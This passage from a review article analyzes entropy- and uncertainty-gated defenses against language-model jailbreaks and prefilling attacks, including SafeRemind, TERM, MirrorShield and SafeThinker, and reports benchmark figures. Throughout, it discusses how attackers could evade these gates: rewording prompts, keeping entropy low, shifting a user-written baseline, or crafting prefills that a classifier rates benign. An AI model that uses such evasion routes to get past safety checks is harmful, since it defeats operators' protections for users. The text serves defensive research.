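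In one comparison of harmful and harmless prompts, measured about two-thirds of the way through the network, average entropy scored 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Monotonicity scored 0.971 on Llama and 0.741 on Gemma. On Qwen, average entropy did better, at 0.889, but monotonicity still scored higher, at 0.939. Over six such comparisons, monotonicity averaged 0.941 on Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma.

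These scores are high, but they don't support a simple rule that uncertainty signals danger. As Llama and Qwen read a harmful prompt, their entropy tended to fall, meaning they became more confident. In Gemma it tended to rise. The trend was also less informative at the final layer, whose probabilities developers can access most easily. On Gemma, the AUROC of one trend measure fell from 0.796 in the middle layers to 0.458 at the final layer.

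More seriously, Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. When they replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with ones that resemble harmful prompts, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma, which means the harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than the harmful ones. If the researchers are right, an attacker may be able to change the score by rewording a request without changing its aim. They leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

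The results also provide little evidence about conflict with safety training, because the Llama and Gemma models were base versions with little or no refusal training. The study did not check whether any prompt led to a harmful answer. A score based only on the prompt is the same with or without a prefill, so a harmful request that passes a gate using that score will also pass with a prefilled answer.

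### A defense that triggers on low entropy

SafeRemind, a defense from *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, already intervenes when a model is confident. At the end of each line of the model's reasoning, it checks the entropy of the next token. If the entropy is below a threshold, SafeRemind inserts a sentence that prompts the model to consider whether the request is safe. By default, it does this at most once per answer.

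SafeRemind's gate is nearly the reverse of one that triggers on high uncertainty. The researchers interpret a drop in entropy as the model committing to a course, and they want it to reconsider before it continues. At any given line, a high-entropy trigger with the same threshold would act exactly when SafeRemind does not. SafeRemind's gate misses cases where the model stays uncertain, but a low-entropy continuation that would evade an ordinary uncertainty gate would trigger it.

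SafeRemind made the models considerably safer. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe rose from 45% to 90.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On another set, JailbreakBench, the researchers also tried inserting a reminder into the reasoning every time:

| | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
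|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Reminder at low entropy | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |
| Reminder every time | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |

The gate preserved most of the model's mathematical ability, but one in ten answers to harmful requests was still unsafe, and over-refusal more than quadrupled. Allowing up to four reminders per answer raised the share of safe answers to 97%, so some of the earlier failures occurred because the gate had reached its reminder limit, not because entropy stayed too high.

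With SafeRemind, between 88% and 97% of answers were safe under four known jailbreak methods. These methods were not built to get around SafeRemind, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker tried to keep entropy above the threshold.

It is also unclear how much the timing of the reminders contributes. The researchers chose low entropy because it tended to come just before the model questioned itself without help. That is a somewhat odd basis for claiming that confident models are less likely to reconsider. A reminder to think about safety may work at many points in the reasoning. Comparing SafeRemind with the same number of reminders placed at random, or at points of high entropy, would show whether confidence is the better trigger.

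## Benchmark tests of entropy-based defenses against known attacks

Perplexity filters, which refuse any prompt above a perplexity threshold, worked well against early automated jailbreaks that added near-gibberish to a harmful request. Attackers then switched to text that reads normally.

In two later comparisons, the filters stopped GCG, an attack that produces garbled text, but not the other attacks. *LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter on the open chat model Vicuna-7B. It cut GCG's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four other attacks succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time, exactly as often as without the filter. *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, on three models, the filter stopped GCG completely and had no effect on nine other attacks.

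### Why the harmless prompts matter

A perplexity filter can look good on a benchmark if the harmless prompts are simpler than the attacks. To remove this advantage, Alshaalan and Rodrigues recorded the perplexity of prompts from three attacks that aim for fluent text, then picked harmless questions with the same spread of perplexities, half of them from a multilingual collection.

They report that ranking attacks above harmless prompts by the perplexity of the whole prompt gave an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six open models, where 0.5 is chance. The matching guarantees a result close to chance, so these figures don't estimate how well a perplexity filter would work on ordinary traffic. They serve as a control, because they show that a detector that does well on this benchmark can't be relying on average perplexity.

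The other main measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The perplexity filter had an F1 score of 0.67, the same score a detector would get by flagging every prompt. Half of the prompts in this benchmark are attacks, so flagging everything gives a precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

A filter can instead look for the most unlikely stretch of a prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried stretches of several lengths and kept the best length for each model. These filters scored between 0.74 and 0.83, so even fluent attacks often contain a few surprising words.

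### Detecting a sustained rise in entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector looks for a lasting rise in next-token entropy as the model reads the user's message. It has four steps:

1. Measure the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that come before every user message. Take the median, μ, and a measure of spread, σ, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ.
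2. Convert the entropy H at each token of the user's message into a standardized value, Z = (H − μ)/σ.
3. Keep a running total that can't fall below zero: W = max(0, previous W + Z − k). The allowance k is zero in the main tests.
4. Raise an alarm if W reaches a threshold h.

Suppose that μ is 2 bits, σ is 0.5 bits and h is 6. A user's request has entropies of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.0 bits, so Z is −1, 1 and 0, and the total goes to 0, 1 and 1. An attacker's suffix then has entropies of 3.0, 2.75 and 3.0 bits. These add 2, 1.5 and 2, which raises the total to 6.5, above h, and triggers the alarm. One surprising word in an ordinary message would add 2 at most, and the next few words would probably cancel it.

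If the suffix had stayed at 2 bits, the total would never have changed. The detector responds only to the added text, not to the harm in the request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that ordinary requests have entropy similar to the system prompt's, whether or not they are malicious. A harmful question in plain words should therefore pass the detector, leaving only the model's own refusal to stop it. The total also does not register falls in entropy, which Nikolenko and colleagues saw in two of their three models when those models processed harmful prompts.

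The benchmark has 1,012 attack prompts from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set each threshold on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Best windowed perplexity filter | Entropy detector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
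| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The entropy detector did at least as well on all six models, but on four of them its advantage was smaller than the standard deviation of its score across the five test splits.

On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts that triggered the alarm were attacks, and the alarm always came inside the suffix. That precision and the F1 score together imply that the detector caught roughly 84% of attacks and flagged roughly 22% of harmless prompts. Refusing a fifth of harmless requests would make a system close to unusable, which is a good reason to use the detector to select prompts for a more accurate check.

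Most of the improvement comes from the running total, not from entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also applied the running total to *surprisal*, the negative log probability of the token that actually appears, which perplexity averages. On LLaMA-2-7B, the running total scored 0.87 with surprisal and 0.82 with entropy. Using only the highest token value gave 0.73 for surprisal and 0.70 for entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

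The entropy detector's advantage over windowed perplexity disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack family out while setting the threshold and then tested on that family, the entropy detector's F1 score averaged between 0.45 and 0.49, and the best windowed filters averaged between 0.47 and 0.51. Much of the drop from about 0.8 is an effect of the measure. A single family has far fewer attacks than there are harmless prompts, so false alarms lower the F1 score more. With 200 attacks, 1,012 harmless prompts and the same error rates as above, it would fall to about 0.57. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts, stayed comparable between the two methods. The detector therefore seems to transfer to new attack families about as well as a windowed perplexity filter does.

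### The same detector as a gate for LLaMA Guard

In a separate test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard. They built a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks, and gave the harmless prompts higher perplexity than the attacks. They tested two versions of the classifier:

| | Calls saved | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
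| LLaMA Guard 1 on every prompt | 0% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA Guard 1 behind the gate | 42.2% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 on every prompt | 0% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 behind the gate | 33.8% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

With the first version, the F1 score rose slightly even though recall fell by three percentage points, because the gate prevented some false alarms on harmless prompts. The drop in recall means that about 22 attacks LLaMA Guard would have caught never reached it. With the second version, the number was about 14.

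A loss this small suggests that the gate fired on most attacks. If LLaMA Guard 1 recognizes attacks that trigger the gate as well as it recognizes those that don't, the gate fired on 0.82/0.85, or about 96%, of attacks. But it also fired on most of the harmless traffic. Of the 9,996 prompts it sent to the classifier, at least 9,272 were harmless. An operator who could check only a tenth of all traffic would need a much higher threshold, and recall at that threshold could be much worse.

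The savings also depend on how the researchers chose the threshold. The table uses the threshold that saved the most calls while keeping the F1 score, rounded to two decimals, at its highest value. At the threshold with the highest exact F1 score, the entropy gate saved 22.3% of calls with the first version and 16.7% with the second. This was still better than the alternatives, as windowed perplexity saved 18.2% and 13.5% under the same selection rule, and the perplexity of the whole prompt saved 8 of 17,297 calls with the first version.

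Part of this test was harder than a purely static one because some of the GCG suffixes were made to get past LLaMA Guard as well as the model, but none were made to get past the gate.

### TERM: changing the model when its attention spreads out

TERM uses attention entropy instead of next-token entropy, and it changes the model's computation instead of calling a classifier. Dang and colleagues first average the attention entropy over the last tokens of the prompt, at one layer of the model. For each new token of the answer, TERM then does the following:

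1. Average the attention entropy over the most recent tokens and subtract the prompt's average and a small margin. Call the result Δ.
2. Divide Δ by its own recent typical size, and pass the result through a steep S-shaped function to get an activation η between 0 and 1.
3. Update a running signal: C = ρ × previous C + (1 − ρ) × η.
4. Multiply the layer's update at the most recent positions by ω = 1 − βC, limited to the range from −1 to 1.

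Each layer of a language model adds an update to the model's internal representation of the text, and ω scales that update. At ω = 1 the update is unchanged, at 0 the layer adds nothing, and at −1 it subtracts what it would have added.

The formula is smooth, but the published settings make it act much like a switch. On Llama-3.1-8B, ρ is 0.5 and β is 9. If η is close to 1 for a single token, C rises from 0 to 0.5, and 1 − 9 × 0.5 = −3.5, which is far below the limit of −1, so one token is enough to reverse the update completely. TERM does almost nothing unless attention is more spread out than it was at the end of the prompt. The size of the rise in attention entropy hardly matters, because step 2 divides it out.

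Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven attacks and on two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with GPT-4o judging the answers:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, no defense | 38.14% | 41.43% | 30.29% |
| Attacks blocked, TERM | 97.00% | 98.43% | 89.29% |
| Over-refusal, no defense | 5.60% | 5.00% | 13.73% |
| Over-refusal, TERM | 1.43% | 0.60% | 6.77% |

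Defenses rarely reduce both missed attacks and over-refusals. TERM blocked more attacks on average than seven other defenses on all three models, although the closest, AdaSteer, blocked between 86% and 92%. The gains varied much more across the Qwen3 models. The share of blocked attacks rose from 44.57% to 87.00% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.71% to 68.43% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, it rose from 72.71% to 79.14%, but over-refusal also rose, from 2.87% to 7.40%.

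Removing parts of the method on Llama-3.1-8B shows what each one does:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.00% | 1.43% |
| Without the prompt baseline | 93.71% | 77.83% |
| Without the running signal | 94.00% | 83.40% |
| Without dividing by recent size | 40.86% | 4.63% |
| Without reversing the update | 41.71% | 3.30% |

Weakening the layer's update without reversing it blocked barely more attacks than using no defense. The baseline and the running signal do little to block attacks, but without them the model refuses most harmless requests.

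TERM can also make an attack succeed. On Qwen3-14B, it blocked 15.85% of attack prompts that had previously worked, and let through 8.62% that the model had previously refused. TERM must have been active on the prompts it newly let through, since the model would otherwise still have refused them, so these failures are not confident misses.

### How many attacks an entropy alarm would miss

Dang and colleagues also ran their three main models without intervening, to compare how well different signals identify attack prompts. They set each signal's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless calibration prompts, and monitored the first 32 tokens of each answer. Attention entropy flagged 75.10% of attack prompts. Next-token entropy flagged 16.00%, even though they used the calibration data to choose whether high or low entropy should count as suspicious.

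We can use the second figure to roughly estimate confident misses. Without a defense, an average of 63.4% of the attacks succeeded on these models. Even if all of the 16.0% of attempts that were flagged had succeeded, 63.4 − 16.0 = 47.4% of all attempts succeeded without setting off the alarm. That is about three-quarters of the successful attacks, and none of the attackers were trying to keep entropy low. The estimate assumes that the models answered much the same way in both experiments. Checking entropy beyond the first 32 tokens might catch more attacks, but it would also create more chances for false alarms on harmless answers. The same calculation gives no minimum for attention entropy, because that alarm flagged more attempts than succeeded.

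TERM's own running signal flagged almost no attacks when high values counted as suspicious, as they do in the defense. It flagged 77.29% when the calibration data determined whether high or low values counted as suspicious. The signal therefore seems to rise at least as much on harmless prompts as on attacks, so TERM can't be succeeding simply because it activates more often on attacks. The intervention itself may affect the two differently. In an analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, it moved the model's internal states toward refusal on harmful prompts and away from refusal on harmless ones. TERM's high blocking rate is good evidence that the intervention works on these attacks, but much weaker evidence that rising attention entropy indicates an attack.

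The choice of harmless prompts also matters here. When Dang and colleagues compared harmful requests with grade-school mathematics problems, attention entropy separated them almost perfectly at the best layers. When they used ordinary harmless instructions instead, the AUROC was near or below 0.5 at many layers. A developer who tested only on the mathematics problems could conclude that attention entropy detects harm, when it may only detect that a request isn't a mathematics problem.

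### Whose text sets the baseline

Both defenses compare entropy with a baseline. Alshaalan and Rodrigues take the baseline from the system prompt, which the operator writes and an ordinary user can't change. Dang and colleagues take it from the end of the prompt, which is largely the user's own text.

A baseline taken from the user's text adapts to each request. Subtracting it removes the effect of an unusual language or style that raises attention entropy throughout a message. In the ablation, over-refusal rose to 77.83% without this subtraction. A baseline taken from the system prompt can't adapt to each request, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues accept that harmless prompts unlike those used for calibration could trigger unnecessary interventions.

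The drawback is that TERM compares the answer with a reference that the attacker partly writes. If some wording raises attention entropy at the end of the prompt, a later rise will look smaller. With the operator's baseline, the attacker can influence only one side of the comparison. This removes one way of evading the detector, but a message can still evade it by staying below the fixed baseline.

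Dang and colleagues varied the length of the prompt baseline from 2 to 256 tokens, and neither the blocking rate nor over-refusal changed at all. This suggests the baseline isn't sensitive to accidental differences in what it covers. The result doesn't show what happens when someone writes the prompt to shift the baseline.

### When the answers agree

*Semantic entropy* measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. A developer samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy from each group's share of the answers. If five of ten answers refuse a request and five give the same harmful instructions, the semantic entropy is 1 bit. It is zero if all ten refuse or if all ten give the same harmful instructions.

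A gate that triggers on high semantic entropy would therefore tend to catch jailbreaks that work about half the time and miss those that work reliably. With the two groups above, a jailbreak that works 95% of the time has a semantic entropy of only 0.29 bits. Harmful answers may differ in content, which would raise the score, but answers to any harmless open-ended question may differ too. A developer could weight each group by how dangerous it is, so that the score is also high when every answer complies. The score would then depend mainly on the judgment of harm, and disagreement between answers would add little.

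LightDefense provides some evidence that a model's answers to a harmful prompt tend to agree with each other. Yang and colleagues make small changes to a prompt, collect the model's answers to the different versions, and define uncertainty as one minus the average similarity between the answers. Uncertainty had a correlation of −0.86 with the prompts' harmfulness, as rated by Google's Perspective API, an automated text classifier. They suggest that harmful prompts often use specific, unambiguous language. Their measure is not semantic entropy, but it also rises when answers differ, so a gate triggered by disagreement would have missed the most harmful prompts in this data.

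Their defense therefore responds to low uncertainty instead of high. It acts only when uncertainty is 0.6 or lower, making cautious words more likely in the first three tokens of the answer, and the adjustment grows as uncertainty falls. On Vicuna-7B, this reduced unsafe answers to the harmful prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, from 92% to 4%, and the model still answered 96.2% of the harmless ones. When the adjustment had the same strength for every prompt, unsafe answers fell to 2%, but the model answered only 62.2% of the harmless prompts.

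Yang and colleagues report that the threshold matters more than any other setting. To evade their gate, an attacker would want a prompt whose harmful answers vary a lot when its wording changes slightly, which is the opposite of what evades an ordinary uncertainty gate. Such an attack might be hard to make reliable, but they did not test this. They call GCG adaptive, but it was not designed to raise the score that their gate uses.

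This result is consistent with the rise in entropy that Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next word while it reads a suffix, while Yang and colleagues measured how much its answers vary. A strange suffix can make the next word hard to predict and still lead to the same answer every time.

### Comparing a prompt with harmless look-alikes

MirrorShield avoids choosing between high and low entropy. For each prompt, Pu and colleagues generate "mirrors", which are harmless sentences with a similar length and grammatical structure. They compare the attention entropy of the prompt with that of one mirror, and the attention entropy of that mirror with that of another:

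ratio = |H(mirror 1) − H(mirror 2)| / |H(prompt) − H(mirror 1)|

For a harmless prompt, the two differences should be about the same size, so the ratio is close to 1. A jailbreak differs more from its mirror, so its ratio is lower. If the ratio falls below a threshold, MirrorShield simplifies and retests the prompt until the ratio is high enough.

Because the formula uses absolute differences, it treats unusually low attention entropy as just as suspicious as unusually high attention entropy. An attacker would therefore have to match the mirrors' attention entropy, not just stay on one side of a threshold. Against ten attacks, the defense reduced the average success rate from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2, from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 72.7% to 2.2% on Mistral.

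MirrorShield depends heavily on good mirrors. When Pu and colleagues dropped the requirement that mirrors match the prompt's length, the attacks succeeded as often as with no defense. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. On 100 harmless and 100 jailbreak prompts, MirrorShield classified 97% correctly with a threshold of 0.80, but only 75% with 0.90. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that it "may miss subtle adversarial manipulations that lie beyond attention patterns".

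### Combining entropy with other signals

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three defenses for Llama 3 8B. The first rejects an input if the entropy of the answer's first token is above a threshold. The second is a version of the model trained to indicate when it is uncertain. The third removes the strongest shared pattern from the model's internal representation of the input. A small network selects which of the three to rely on for each input.

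Abouzaid and colleagues mostly tested attacks that make a model answer factual or common-sense questions wrongly, rather than jailbreaks. On the fact-checking set FEVER, these attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time without a defense, 43.6% with the entropy rule alone and 13.2% with the combined defense. The researchers conclude that the entropy rule causes fewer false alarms than the uncertainty-trained model but may miss more attacks.

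Their appendix suggests why. It lists the average rise in entropy that each of four attacks caused and, separately, each attack's success rate against the undefended model on FEVER. The two that raised entropy least, by 0.12 and 0.30, succeeded 88% and 98% of the time. The two that raised it most, by 0.48 and 0.55, succeeded 80% and 65% of the time. Four attacks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that an attack can work without raising entropy much.

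On jailbreaks, the combination refused 97.3% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 85.7% of those in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online. These sets contain only attacks, so the figures don't show how many harmless prompts the system would refuse. Abouzaid and colleagues also used an entropy threshold of 2.50 for AdvBench and 0.67 for DAN, so the entropy rule would reject a prompt with a first-token entropy of 1.5 in one test and accept it in the other. An operator doesn't know which set a request resembles, and a single threshold would probably do worse on at least one of them.

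### Attacks made before the defense

A signal that fails against known attacks, as next-token entropy did in Dang and colleagues' comparison, will also fail against attackers who put in more effort, but passing benchmark tests doesn't show that a signal will keep working.

This also makes comparisons between perplexity and entropy somewhat unfair. Several attacks in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark were designed to produce text with low perplexity, so the perplexity filters, unlike the entropy detector, faced attacks already adapted to them.

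Entropy may be harder to suppress because attackers benefit from it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible words to choose from at each position. An attacker limited to low-entropy text has fewer ways to make a suffix both fluent and effective. If this limits attackers enough, successful suffixes will raise entropy even when their designers try to avoid it. None of these five studies tests this prediction.

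Most of the researchers recognize this gap. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work, and Abouzaid and colleagues do the same for attacks aimed at their whole system. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect attackers to try suffixes that minimize entropy shifts, and they recommend pairing their detector with a classifier that judges meaning. But if the classifier runs only when the detector flags a prompt, a suffix that evades the detector gets past the classifier too.

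## A controlled comparison: the same defense applied always and applied only when unsure

To measure how much protection is lost with a gate, researchers have to run the same defense twice, once on every request and once only on the requests the gate selects. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did this with LLaMA Guard, and their gate lowered recall by two or three percentage points. *SafeThinker*, published in January 2026, allows a similar comparison for prefilled answers, where the loss was more than ten times as large.

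### How SafeThinker sorts requests

SafeThinker's gate is a small classifier that reads the final layer of the model it protects. The researchers trained it on 6,000 harmless instructions and conversations and 4,950 harmful requests. For each input it gives two probabilities, p_harm and p_safe, and compares the gap between them with a margin δ:

- p_harm − p_safe greater than δ: refuse with a fixed message
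- p_safe − p_harm greater than δ: let a safety-tuned copy of the model answer
- any smaller gap: let the original model answer under *guarded decoding*, which changes how it chooses its first words

The researchers set δ to 0.7. If the two probabilities add up to one, every input with p_harm between 0.15 and 0.85 counts as uncertain.

To make the safety-tuned copy, the researchers used the training method that Qi and colleagues developed against shallow safety alignment. The training data included 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the copy learned to refuse from the first word. The rest of the time, it was given between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from that point, which is almost exactly the situation that prefilling creates. The researchers also mixed in ordinary answers from the original model to preserve the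 copy's other abilities.

Guarded decoding builds on work by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*. They noticed that words that begin a refusal remain among a model's likeliest next tokens even when a jailbreak succeeds, and they raised the probability of those words by mixing in predictions from a safety-trained version of the model. SafeThinker does something similar for the first two tokens the model writes:

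1. Find the tokens that both the original model and the safety-tuned copy consider likely.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two models' probabilities for these tokens. It is 1 if they favor the same tokens in the same proportions and near 0 if they favor different ones.
3. If the similarity is below 0.2, use the copy's favorite token.
4. Otherwise, choose from a mixture that gives the original model a weight of 0.2 and the copy a weight of 0.8.

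Suppose that only two tokens matter, one that starts a compliant answer and one that starts a refusal. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, and the copy gives them 0.10 and 0.80. The similarity is about 0.18, so the copy determines the first token and the answer starts with a refusal. If the original model had been less sure, at 0.70 and 0.25, the similarity would be 0.45. The mixture would give the compliant token a weight of 0.22 and the refusal token 0.69, so a refusal would still be likely.

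### What the gate costs against prefilling

The researchers tested prefilling on Llama-3-8B with 330 harmful requests, starting each response with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of an existing harmful answer. They then removed parts of SafeThinker to see what each one contributed. The table shows the attack success rates. All three gated versions, including the full system, also refuse any request that the gate rates harmful.

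| Version | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Guarded decoding on every request | 5.8% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Gated: guarded decoding if uncertain, original model if benign | 38.0% | 43.3% | 42.4% |
| Gated: original model if uncertain, safety-tuned copy if benign | 35.8% | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| Safety-tuned copy on every request | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
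| Full system | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

Restricting guarded decoding to uncertain requests raised the attack success rate by 32 to 35 percentage points. Most of the extra successes were harmful requests that the gate confidently rated benign. We can estimate their share by comparing the gated version with the full system, which treats uncertain requests identically and differs only in which model answers requests rated benign. The full system let through 3.3% of attacks with 10-token prefills, so at most 3.3 points of the gated version's 38.0% can have come through guarded decoding. At least 34.7 points, about nine-tenths of the total, therefore came from requests confidently rated benign. For the longer prefills, the same calculation gives 37.8 and 37.9 points.

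The prefilled text in these attacks came from a collection of harmful answers made for earlier research and was not designed to fool the classifier. The classifier's ratings of such inputs were scattered across all three categories. The researchers explain that many harmful openings resemble ordinary text. The classifier's training data also contained only ordinary conversations and plain harmful requests, with no prefilled answers. An attacker who knew about the classifier could look for openings that it rates benign, and would probably succeed more often.

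Such attacks bypass guarded decoding, so the full system answers requests rated benign with the safety-tuned copy instead of the unprotected model. When the copy answered every request, only 0.6% of prefilling attacks succeeded. The gate's mistakes therefore do little damage, and nearly all of the full system's remaining failures probably occurred on requests sent to guarded decoding.

The benefit of the gate is less clear. Guarded decoding affects only two tokens, so using it on every request should add little computation, and the operator has to keep the copy in memory anyway. The gate could still improve the quality of ordinary answers, but the researchers don't report quality for the versions without a gate. The closest comparison is with SafeDecoding, which runs on every request. On MT-Bench, a test that scores conversations from 1 to 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.56 with no defense, 6.39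 with SafeThinker and 5.80 with SafeDecoding. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, SafeDecoding scored slightly higher than SafeThinker, at 7.01 against 6.92.

Applying a defense to every request doesn't help if the defense itself is weak. With SafeDecoding, more than 80% of attacks with 20-token prefills succeeded on Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues trained SafeDecoding's safety model on refusals of 36 harmful requests, without examples of responses that start harmfully and then recover. This difference in training is a plausible reason why guarded decoding did so much better.

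### Ordinary jailbreaks and the width of the uncertain band

The gate cost much less against ordinary jailbreaks, which it mostly rated uncertain. These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B for five known methods:

| Attack | No defense | Guarded decoding on every request | Guarded decoding only if uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 17.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PAIR | 9.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
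| Jailbroken | 17.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| DeepInception | 23.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% |

DeepInception is a partial exception. The full system stopped every DeepInception attack, so all the successes in the last column must have come from requests rated benign.

An appendix shows how the margin δ affects the gate's ratings on Qwen2.5-7B. Adding up the results for the five jailbreak methods and three sets of harmless requests gives:

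| Margin δ | Attacks rated benign (of 951) | Attacks rated uncertain (of 951) | Harmless requests rated benign (of 3,051) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 23 | 860 | 3,043 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 937 | 3,043 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 951 | 1,318 |

At a margin of 0.7, the gate sends almost all attacks and almost no harmless requests to guarded decoding, but the separation is narrow. When the margin rose to 0.8, all 1,572 database questions in one harmless set went from benign to uncertain. If the two probabilities add up to one, each of these questions had a p_safe between 0.85 and 0.90. Twenty-one attacks had a p_safe between 0.80 and 0.85, so a small increase in p_safe would have led the gate to rate them benign.

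A wider band would catch such attacks, but at 0.8 more than half of the harmless requests would also go through guarded decoding. The appendix doesn't give these counts for prefilled answers, so it doesn't show how wide the band must be to catch most of them.

On ordinary jailbreak requests, the cascade in *CT0* also kept about 70% of the improvement in recall that came from using the slower judge on every request. Recall was 88.9% with the fast classifier alone, 94.4% with the cascade, and 96.6% with the judge on every request. A company ran this test on its own model, and the attacks were not designed to get past its classifier.

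The type of attack can matter even more than these results suggest. *False Floors* (2026) examines systems that use a request's predicted risk to choose which model answers it. One model flagged 99% to 100% of attacks written with three templates, 45% with a fourth and 6.7% with a fifth. The template it flagged least often also had the highest success rate.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

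The gated version also refuses requests rated harmful, while the ungated version sends every request to guarded decoding. A cleaner test would refuse the same requests in both. But the extra refusals can only have helped the gated version, so they can't explain why it did worse.

A more serious concern is that the published figures aren't fully consistent. Each request that the gate doesn't refuse is sent to the unprotected model by exactly one of the two partial versions of SafeThinker. Adding the attack success rates of these two versions and subtracting the full system's rate should therefore give no more than the rate with no defense. For 10-token prefills the result is 70.5%, below the 81.5% with no defense. For 40-token prefills it is 79.1%, although only 68.5% of attacks succeeded with no defense. Randomness in the models' word choices could explain some of this excess, but more than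 ten points is hard to explain by chance alone. Even an error of that size would leave most of the 35-point gap between the gated and ungated versions.

The researchers also used an AI model, DeepSeek, to decide which answers were harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that general chat models used as judges missed many answers that people considered harmful, and often changed their verdict if an answer began with a refusal. Guarded decoding changes the start of an answer, so this could bias the comparison. If some answers began like refusals and then complied, the judge may have made guarded decoding look safer than it was, especially when it was applied to every request.

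*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that specialized safety judges were only slightly better than chance at classifying answers produced under attack. That study covered only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which were probably harder than average to classify. Neither study tested DeepSeek. Checking a sample of answers from both versions by hand would be a simple way to find out whether the gap is real.

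The ablation also covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested the full system on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where it reduced the success rate of 10-token prefills from 32.1% to 11.5%, a much smaller improvement than on Llama-3-8B. They didn't compare guarded decoding with and without the gate on that model, so the effect of gating could be quite different there.

Despite these problems, the ablation is good evidence that a gate can remove most of a defense's benefit even when no one is trying to evade it, though the exact size of the loss is much less certain.

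### Defenses that act only when the guide is confident

Some defenses steer a large model with a smaller guide model that acts only when it is confident. Their designers argue that an unsure guide mostly adds noise. An attacker would want to confuse this kind of guide, but would want SafeThinker's gate to confidently rate the input as benign.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, apply this idea to models that write computer code. Their guide is a small model trained to write secure code, which proposes a token at each step. An earlier method, CoSec+, accepts the proposal if

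(main model's probability for the token) / (guide's probability for the token) > 0.3

This rule accepts proposals more readily when the guide is unsure. Suppose the main model gives a token a probability of 0.02. If the guide is confident and gives it 0.90, the ratio is about 0.02 and the main model picks the token instead. If the guide is unsure and also gives it 0.02, the ratio is 1 and the proposal is accepted. CoGATE adds a gate that uses the guide only when the guide's highest token probability, or a measure based on its entropy, is above a threshold.

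On CWEval, a benchmark that checks whether code is both secure and working, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 44.2% with CoSec+ and 56.8% with the entropy gate. But a gate can also suppress useful guidance. In a separate security test with the much smaller StarCoder-1B, 56.4% of programs were secure with CoSec+, 40.9% with no guide, and 37.7% with the entropy gate.

CoGATE is inactive when code is unlike the guide's training data, leaving the main model to decide alone. Hu and colleagues write that ambiguous and unfamiliar points in a program are "disproportionately the security-decisive ones". Ignoring the guide at these points makes sense if it is no better than chance, but doing so leaves the code unprotected where protection may matter most.

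TUSA, a method from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, uses a guide with only 4 million parameters. The guide estimates whether the main model should keep or reject each token it proposes. TUSA multiplies two quantities to decide whether the guide may act:

score = (ln 2 − entropy of the guide's decision) × rarity of the token

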